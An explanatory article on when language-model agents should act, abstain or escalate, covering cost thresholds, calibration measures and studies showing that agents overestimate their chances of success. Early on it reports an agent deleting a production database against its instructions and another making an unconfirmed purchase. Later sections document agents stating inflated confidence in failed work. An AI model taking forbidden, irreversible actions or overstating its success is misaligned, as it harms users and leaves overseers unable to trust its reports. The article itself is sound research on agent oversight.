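# Whether language-model agents escalate when they are likely to fail

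## The choice to act, abstain or ask, and how it relates to the chance of failure

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over several steps. The model reads the request, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and picks the next step. At each step the agent can act on its own answer, abstain or escalate. Abstaining means giving no answer, whether or not anyone else takes over. Escalating means handing the decision to a person or a stronger system, and includes asking the user a question. Agents usually make this choice without stating it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent makes a tool call or commits a change, it has already chosen not to ask.

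Acting without asking can be expensive. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite both among the failures of agents that had looked capable in internal tests. (Neither incident reveals whether the agent had any sign that it was about to go wrong. They show the price of an unasked failure, and little about its cause.)

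Questions also take up a person's time, and an agent that always asks saves nobody any work. Needless questions are easy to produce in experiments. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer a multiple-choice question or give up points to consult an expert. Under the largest penalty, a model scored lower with a correct expert answer than with a wrong answer of its own. All seven still consulted the expert, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials depending on the model. In a wider run with 46 models from nine developers, 16 asked on more than half the questions under the same penalty.

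So neither more asking nor less asking is good in itself. What matters is whether the agent asks when it would otherwise have failed.

### Noticing, estimating, comparing

Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel "the Thursday meeting", and the calendar has two that day. To handle this well, the agent has to notice that the request fits both, estimate the chance that its preferred reading is right, and ask the user if that chance is below some threshold. Failing at any of these steps can lead it to cancel the wrong meeting.

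DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju model only the later part of this sequence. The agent makes a prediction, estimates its probability of being correct, and weighs the expected loss from acting against the expected loss from escalating. That is enough for an experiment in which the researcher stops the agent and asks it to choose. On a long task nobody stops the agent, and if a step raises no doubt, the agent never makes the estimate, so noticing should be treated as a separate step.

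*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 before each action, separately from its confidence in the action. A rating of 0 means that the goal specifies every detail, and 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state. The agent must ask for clarification when its uncertainty reaches a set level. Both ratings can be high at once, for example when an agent is quite sure that it can delete a calendar entry but has no idea which entry to delete.

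An agent has to estimate its chance of success over the whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines this estimate as the probability that the full trajectory of steps, tool calls and observations ends in success. That probability can be far lower than the confidence at any single step. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the task, it succeeds about 67% of the time.

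*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model's stated confidence typically needs an external rule to turn it into a decision. The method proposed there trains the model to compare its confidence with a target written in the prompt. Without such a rule or training, models may report a sensible confidence and then not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test for this gap with a framework called RiskEval.

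### Where the threshold lies

The best threshold follows from the costs alone. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's own answer is right, $c_l$ the cost of escalating (the person's time) and $c_w$ the larger cost of a wrong action. A right action costs nothing. Escalating then costs $c_l$ for certain, while acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average, and acting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_l, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

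If cancelling the wrong meeting does four times as much harm as asking a question, then $c_w = 4$, $c_l = 1$ and the threshold is 0.75. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. At a ratio of 2, the agent should act if its chance of being right is above 50%, and at a ratio of 50, that chance should be about 98%.

This assumes that the agent's estimate is correct. If the true chance of picking the right meeting is 0.6 and the agent overestimates it by 0.2, the agent puts the chance at 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.75, and cancels the meeting. The expected loss is $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, compared with 1 for asking. An agent with a constant bias $\mu$ behaves as if the threshold were $0.75 - \mu$. Here that is 0.55, so the agent wrongly acts on every task whose true chance of success lies between 0.55 and 0.75. An agent that underestimates itself by 0.2 behaves as if the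 threshold were 0.95, and asks about tasks between 0.75 and 0.95 that it should have done without asking. Each misjudged task adds $c_w$ times the distance between its true chance and the correct threshold to the expected loss, so in this example the bias adds at most $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ per task.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of such a bias, in either direction. They prove this by moving the threshold and adding up the cost of the tasks it passes over, so the increase depends on how many tasks lie in that range. A bias of 0.2 does harm on middling tasks, but it changes none of an agent's decisions if its tasks are all either nearly certain to succeed (0.95) or nearly hopeless (0.2).

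Work on question answering usually sets the problem up as a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has an expected score of $p - (1-p)\lambda$, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The two thresholds are equivalent. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses $1+\lambda$, so substituting $c_l = 1$ and $c_w = 1 + \lambda$ into the first formula gives the second. A cost ratio of 4 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 3, and both give a threshold of 0.75.

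Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, choose the confidence threshold first and derive the penalty from it. They propose instructing the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty for mistakes ($\lambda = 0$), so the threshold is zero and a test-taker who wants the highest score should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at grade this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a software patch passes its unit tests. This gives developers a reason to build models that rarely abstain, but it does not by itself establish that any particular model learned the habit from such grading.

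Chow published the rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to label an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the classifier's probability of being right is above a threshold. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the classifier should answer whenever that probability exceeds 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent can therefore decide well with a crude estimate, provided the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold.

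Both formulas take for granted that handing over the decision settles it. When the helper can be wrong as well, the comparison has to include the helper's accuracy. You and colleagues give each correct answer 1 point, whoever supplies it, and charge the model a fixed fee $c_0$ and a waiting cost $w$ for consulting an expert who is right with probability $a_H$. Consulting is worthwhile when

$$p < a_H - c_0 - w.$$

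If an expert is right 80% of the time and the total penalty for asking is 0.1, a model should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 0.7. If the penalty for waiting rises to 1.5, that threshold becomes negative, so the model should never ask, however unsure it is.

Their results illustrate why estimating and comparing need separate tests. All seven models asked more often when their confidence was lower, so some form of the estimate was affecting the decision. But the confidence threshold for asking hardly moved. When asking was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the formula implied that asking should rise by 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points, but the observed changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, yet when given the accuracies and the cost, they chose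 the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. When given both expected scores, they did so on 83.4% to 99.7%. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning mode, so the figures may well understate what a model does when it can work through the calculation first.

### Measuring the quality of a confidence estimate

An estimate can be wrong in its level or wrong in its ordering. Calibration concerns the level. An agent is calibrated if, for every value $q$, the tasks to which it gives confidence $q$ succeed with frequency $q$:

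$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q.$$

If an agent is well calibrated, it should succeed at eight of ten tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Discrimination is whether it gives higher confidence to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails. An agent that gives 30% to a task it completes and 20% to a task it fails has ordered them correctly, even if the percentages themselves are inaccurate.

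The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compute it by sorting the $N$ cases into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and observed success rate $\bar y_b$ in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of cases $n_b$.

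$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b \rvert$$

Suppose an agent has ten tasks. It states a 0.9 chance of success on each of five tasks and completes four of them, and it states 0.6 on each of the other five and completes two. The gaps between stated confidence and success rate are 0.1 and 0.2, each with half the weight, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. With so few tasks, this figure would be very noisy. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the number always comes from a finite sample.

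The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an agent states a 0.9 probability of success, a success adds 0.01 to the sum and a failure adds 0.81. Agent A scores 0.225. The score depends on both the level of the stated probabilities and how well they rank successes above failures. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

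AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\#\{c_{\text{succ}} > c_{\text{fail}}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{c_{\text{succ}} = c_{\text{fail}}\}}{n_{\text{succ}} \cdot n_{\text{fail}}}$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. Agent A has six successes and four failures, which make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 17/24, or about 0.71. The treatment of ties matters when an agent reports only a few round confidence values. Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that counts only strict wins, which taken literally would give A a score of 0.5.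 They also report calibration error and Brier score as one minus the usual value, so that higher is better for every measure.

Two more invented agents, with the same six successes and four failures, show how much the measures can differ. The last column applies the penalties used above, 1 for each escalation and 4 for each wrong action.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Total cost at a threshold of 0.75 |
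|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on five tasks, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 9 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 0.3 on each success, 0.2 on each failure | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 10 |

B is perfectly calibrated but gives every task the same estimate, so it escalates all ten. C has by far the worst calibration and also escalates all ten, but anyone with a record of its outcomes could move its threshold to 0.25, and it would then escalate exactly the four failures at a total cost of 4. Moving B's threshold would not help, because B cannot tell one task from another. A is overconfident in both groups, but it makes the same choices it would have made with the correct estimates of 0.8 and 0.4, because neither error moves an estimate across the threshold. For deciding when to ask, the ability to rank tasks by their chance of success is harder to supply than accurate confidence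 levels, because someone outside the agent can correct a consistent error in those levels.

Calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. The agents gave their confidence ratings after finishing the task, too late to use them in deciding whether to ask before acting.

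### Escalation rate and tracking

An agent's escalation rate can match its failure rate even when it escalates the wrong tasks, so comparing the two can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent would fail 40 of 100 tasks if it never asked. If it escalates 40 tasks at random, on average it catches 16 failures, misses the other 24 and interrupts someone needlessly 24 times. If it escalates exactly the 40 tasks it would have failed, it catches every failure. The escalation rate is 40% in both cases, but only the second version shows tracking, which means escalating more often on tasks the agent would have got wrong than on tasks it would have got right. The random version escalates 40% of both kinds of task, while the perfect version escalates 100% of the tasks it would have failed and 0% of the others.

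With the costs used above, the total is 160 if the agent never asks, 136 if it asks about a random 40% of tasks, 100 if it asks about every task, and 40 if it asks only about the tasks it would fail. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and can't tell which ones it will fail should therefore ask about all of them, since its estimated chance of success on each is 0.6, below the 0.75 threshold.

An agent can escalate only cases it got wrong and still miss most of its errors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an agent that investigated 60 possible frauds and reached the correct verdict in 39. The system escalated two cases, both of which the agent had got wrong, and the other 19 wrong verdicts went through automatically. Those two escalations are weak evidence that the system can pick out errors, because two cases drawn at random from the 60 would both be errors about 12%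 of the time. The developers also wrote the escalation rule after inspecting the same cases, so they call the result exploratory.

When a model rarely asks or abstains, it can also be impossible to measure whether it does so when it is likely to fail. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed a helper's instructions to place pieces and could ask which piece the helper meant. GPT-5 asked by far the most. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the data to show whether they asked at the right times.

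*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies a small model that can pass questions to a larger one. It compares each escalation signal with a random control like the one in the example above, which escalates the same number of questions and is averaged over 20 draws, and with an oracle that always chooses correctly. The main signal is how much several sampled answers from the small model disagree in meaning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this signal separated the small model's mistakes from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.871, and using it gave accuracy up to nine points higher than escalating the same number of questions at random.

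The same signal also looked strong on a synthetic arithmetic test, but a rule that used only the length of the numbers and the count of operations did just as well without calling a model. If an agent asks about every task that looks hard, its asking will track its chance of failure to some extent on most benchmarks. A control like this is needed to tell whether the agent's confidence reflects anything more than how hard the task looks.

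They also distinguish whether the small model is wrong from whether escalating would correct the error. Both models succeed on easy questions, only the large model succeeds on moderately hard ones, and both fail on the hardest. Escalating the hardest questions therefore gains nothing, even though the small model fails on them. Escalating to a person also gains nothing when that person is no better placed to answer than the agent. The formula of You and colleagues accounts for this possibility, but the simple threshold $1 - c_l/c_w$ does not.

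## The chances of success that agents state, against how often they succeed

A threshold for asking for help is only useful if the agent has an estimate of its chance of success to compare with the threshold. The simplest way to get an estimate is to prompt a model for a number between 0 and 100. Researchers can do this before the task, while the agent is working or after it has finished, and the model has different information at each point.

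In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues compare estimates of success made before, during and after the same coding tasks. Before the task, the estimating model gets the task description and can read the repository and its version history. It cannot edit files or run code, so it judges from signs such as how complex the code is. During the task, it gets the trajectory so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, and is prompted to look for signs of confusion. After the task, it gets the description and the finished patch, and can explore the changed code but not run the tests.

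Other studies collect the agent's stated chance of success differently. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent itself after it has finished, with the whole conversation still in its context. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent give a confidence level with every action, and compares each one with whether the whole attempt succeeds, because more than one next step can be right.

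### Estimates on 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes averaging about four files and 107 lines. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate instance of the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. Because the same model did both jobs, a weaker estimator can't explain a poor estimate.

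| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | Mean estimate after, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

(Several of these means are the success rate plus the published overconfidence, so they may be off by a point.)

Every mean estimate is at least 20 points too high. The errors are mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

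Answering 50% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25 regardless of how many tasks succeed, and lower scores are better. The agents' estimates scored worse than this under every method. The ordinary review after the task scored 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. The best score was 0.26, from Claude when told to find bugs.

The AUROC, which ignores errors of level, was not much better. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

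| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

The AUROC intervals are wide because 100 tasks yielded only 22 to 35 successes per model. Most of the intervals include 0.5, so the data are compatible with random guessing, but also with an AUROC of 0.7, which would be quite useful for deciding when to ask for help. These ranking results are much less certain than the overconfidence, which is far too large to be sampling error.

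All three models ranked tasks a little better before seeing a patch than after, although they had less information. None of the differences is significant on its own. If there were no real difference, all three models would favour the earlier estimate about one time in eight, and their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they worked on the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. Before the attempt, the model gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the agent would have to know the exact name of a Chromium setting without being able to look it up. After seeing the patch, the model wrote that the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

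They also tried combining the two estimates. Taking the higher one ranked the tasks best for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but it made the overconfidence worse. Taking the lower one reduced the calibration error but ranked the tasks less well than the estimate made before the task. Because the samples were small and several combinations were tried, the 0.68 may just be due to chance.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also found overconfidence in all three of its prompting methods, and proposes that an agent which has already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models that gave estimates before the coding tasks had not yet committed to any action, and their estimates were still 35 to 77 points too high.

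Models do not simply favour their own work. In a small test of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a mean chance of success of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, perhaps only because GPT solved more of the tasks.

A more serious limit is that the estimating model had no decision to make, and the agent writing the patch neither saw the estimate nor had the option to ask for help because of it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a read-only probe also collects a probability that the working agent never uses. An agent deciding whether to ask for help would have to estimate its chances while working, and its estimate could be better or worse than a separate reviewer's.

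### Estimates that fall during the task

If an agent's confidence dropped when an attempt was going wrong, it could stop and ask for help before wasting more effort. Mean confidence fell during these tasks.

| Model | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

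Stated confidence fell on 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. Average confidence on successful attempts stayed within 5 points of the average on failed ones throughout. For Claude, the drop was a little larger on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped sharply would have interrupted slightly more of the attempts that were going well than of those that were failing.

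Kaddour and colleagues call this doubt uninformative. This fits GPT, whose AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.53, and Claude, whose AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. It fits Gemini less well, whose AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point and stayed there. With only 22 successes, that rise could be due to chance, but the data don't show that Gemini's doubt was uninformative.

Calibration improved over the same period, but the ranking did not. GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 only because its estimates moved closer to its success rate. Three quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident on average, with a mean estimate below its success rate. Yet a separate instance of Claude that reviewed the finished patches gave a mean estimate of 61%. A person relying on these numbers would have concluded that most attempts had almost no chance and then, once the patches were ready,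 that most of them were probably fine. Presumably the estimates were low partway through because unfinished work looks like it is failing, and rose at the end because a complete patch looks correct.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that a series of estimates can look acceptable on the usual measures, AUROC and calibration error, and still be badly scaled for deciding when to hand over a task. This can happen because neither measure requires each estimate to match the chance of success given everything that has happened so far.

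### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to list what looks right about a patch, so Kaddour and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, a patch that ultimately failed added a missing book identifier to a list of fields in the OpenLibrary catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and estimated 25%.

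Over the 100 tasks, this prompt lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed attempts given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. A review took 23.4 steps instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

Calibration could have improved for two reasons. The reviewer might be finding real bugs, in which case its estimates should fall further on incorrect patches than on correct ones. Or the prompt might lower its estimates for all patches, which also improves calibration when most patches fail and every estimate starts out too high. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaddour and colleagues compared the average fall on correct and incorrect patches.

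| Model | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount whether the patch was right or wrong, so the extra searching did not help distinguish the two. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more when the patch was wrong, as they should if the reviewer is finding real problems. But those differences could be chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so it is plausible, but not established, that searching added information for these two models.

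If a prompt only lowers the estimates, there is a cheaper way to do that. Platt scaling takes the stated confidence $s$ and converts it to

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to past estimates and outcomes. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the tasks stays the same and only the level changes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, this gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. It did better because the size of the correction comes from the data. GPT's estimates were 39 points too high, and the prompt lowered them by about 12, which left most of the error in place. Platt scaling can lower them by as much as the record of outcomes requires.

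The 0.01 probably overstates how well this would work on new tasks. The fitting and the scoring seem to have used the same tasks, because even a forecaster who knew that GPT's long-run success rate was 35% would typically miss the observed rate on 100 fresh tasks by about 4 points. And since GPT's ranking was weak, most of the rescaled estimates would be fairly close to 35% and would help little in identifying the failures.

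Asking several models for a second opinion would not have exposed the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the task on whether an attempt would succeed, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. They were right in only 13% of those cases. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### What a 73% estimate costs

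Suppose a wrong action costs three times as much as asking a person, so that $c_w = 3$ and $c_l = 1$. The optimal threshold is then $1 - 1/3$, or two thirds. An agent that puts its chance of success at 73% expects to lose $0.27 \times 3 = 0.81$ by acting, which is less than the 1 it would pay for asking, so it acts. If its true chance is 35%, the expected loss from acting is

$$0.65 \times 3 = 1.95.$$

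The agent loses an average of 0.95 more per task by acting than by asking. Over 100 such tasks, it loses 195 if it always acts, 100 if it always asks, and 65 if it asks only about the 65 that would fail.

This calculation assumes that every task has the same estimate and the same chance of success, but GPT's real estimates varied, and some were below two thirds. Still, the averages show that a difference of a few points can change whether an agent asks. Claude's mean estimate of 61% is below the threshold, so it would ask on an average task. That is the right choice at a success rate of 27%, even though the estimate is 34 points too high. The bug-finding prompt lowers GPT's mean from 73% to 61%, so GPT would also ask. On these tasks, the prompt could have reduced GPT's expected loss considerably without giving it any new information. On easier tasks, it would do harm. An agent with an accurate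 estimate of 75% should act, at an expected loss of 0.75, but a 12-point drop would make it ask, at a loss of 1.

### Whether newer models estimate better

Rabanser and colleagues tested more models on other kinds of work, using 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. Afterwards, a prompt asked it to consider whether it had hit errors or ambiguities and to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Because the agent rated its own attempt, the results don't depend on a separate reviewer.

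The group reports that calibration has improved without a matching gain in discrimination. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where it publishes its results, lists 15 agents with overall calibration errors between 0.07 and 0.64 and AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80.0% of the time, was no better at telling its successes from its failures (AUROC 0.54) than the least accurate, which succeeded 16.7% of the time (AUROC 0.57).

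Across those 15 agents, accuracy correlates much more strongly with calibration (about 0.91) than with AUROC (0.53). Part of the correlation with calibration may be automatic, because an agent that always states an 85% chance of success is badly calibrated if it succeeds at 20% of its tasks and well calibrated if it succeeds at 80%, without having learned anything about its own limits.

Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a success rate of 20.5% and a calibration error of 0.67 for a model from March 2024. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% and 0.27 for a model from December 2025. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, each one's mean confidence would be its success rate plus its calibration error, or between 87% and 88% for both. The newer model would then be better calibrated only because it solved more tasks.

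Rabanser and colleagues think that training after pre-training is getting better at reducing overconfidence, and there is some evidence for this. The best-calibrated agent on the tracker had a calibration error of 0.07 at 74.6% accuracy, while the most accurate agent had an error of 0.20, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain differences in calibration. Claude models were generally the best calibrated, and on GAIA Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently underestimated its chances of success. On the airline tasks every agent was severely overconfident, though the newer Claude models were modestly better.

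The same study also measured how accuracy changes when an agent drops the tasks it is least confident about. Accuracy on the remaining tasks should rise if the ratings are informative. On GAIA it rose modestly for most models. On the airline tasks, most models did no better than by dropping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. So the improvement in discrimination on τ-bench starts from a very low level.

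These figures depend on the quality of the benchmark. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys, and an agent that confidently solves a task with a wrong key counts as overconfident. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists a calibration error of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.62, while Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers only the 26 sound tasks, lists 0.19 and 0.75. A similar problem in SWE-bench Pro could account for part of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, although grading errors would have to affect 38 of GPT's 100 attempts to explain all of it.

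There are only 26 sound tasks, so moderate differences in AUROC between models may well be noise. Running each task five times gives a better estimate of how often the agent solves it, but doesn't add new tasks. On GAIA, an early version of the test setup let agents reach the correct answers, for instance through copies of the benchmark online, and an agent that has copied the answer has good reason to be confident. Princeton closed the routes it found before publishing the final results, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

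### Reviews by models released since mid-2026

The closest evidence for the latest models comes from verdicts, not stated probabilities. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review finished code and accept or reject it. The ten include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. For every wrong one, the set also included a correct implementation of the same request by the same coding model.

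The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

The results can be put on the same scale as the earlier ones. For a reviewer that only accepts or rejects, with ties counting as half, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + (\text{share of correct code accepted}) - (\text{share of wrong code accepted})}{2}.$$

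The two shares differed by at most 0.15 for any model, so the AUROC was at most about 0.58. That is the top of the 0.51 to 0.58 range that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews with models from the previous winter.

Cuadron and Gupta's test is harder than the earlier one. In the earlier study, a reviewer could get a good AUROC just by recognising which tasks were difficult. Cuadron and Gupta paired right and wrong code for the same request, so a reviewer had to find the actual mistake. The lack of better results in the later study therefore doesn't prove that the models haven't improved. Accept-or-reject verdicts also don't record confidence. A reviewer may accept one patch at 55% and another at 95%, so these models may be able to rank code somewhat better than their verdicts suggest.

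## Which signals predict failure during a long task, and when

A confidence rating given at the end of a task can stop an agent from submitting a bad answer, but it comes too late to save time or undo actions such as sending an email. To escalate earlier, an agent needs a signal that differs between failing and successful attempts while there is still work to do.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in web research. They ran five open-weight models on 646 questions from three benchmarks, with eight attempts at each question. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, ask for facts that take persistent searching to find, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields. The agents could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls.

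The agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also computed four signals from the model's token probabilities, including perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to the words it wrote. They computed each signal's AUROC at successive points in the attempt, and the AUROC of stated confidence was highest at every point.

| Model | AUROC at 20% of steps | At 50% | At 70% | At the last step |
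|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.60 halfway through the task and still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps. It jumped to 0.85 at the last step, where the AUROC of perplexity averaged about 0.67. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway AUROC to 0.62. Classifiers trained on all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

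An AUROC of 0.60 is of little use for deciding when to interrupt. If a person interrupted every attempt with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of those attempts would have failed without the interruption, compared with 62% of all attempts. At the last step, 95% of the attempts with confidence below 80% failed, but these made up only 46% of all failures.

Nobody can identify the halfway point while the agent is still working, because it depends on how long the attempt will last. If failed attempts tend to be longer or shorter than successful ones, a checkpoint set as a fraction of total length leaks information about the outcome. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured this leak for a different predictor, whose AUROC was 0.63 after 25% of the steps but only 0.57 at a fixed step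 that covered about as much of the attempt. The halfway figures for web research may therefore be slightly better than a live monitor would achieve.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent drops its current line of search and tries another. In one BrowseComp attempt, the agent had to name someone who was a headmaster from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

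| Step | What the agent did | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded that search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the Nobel Prize with the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
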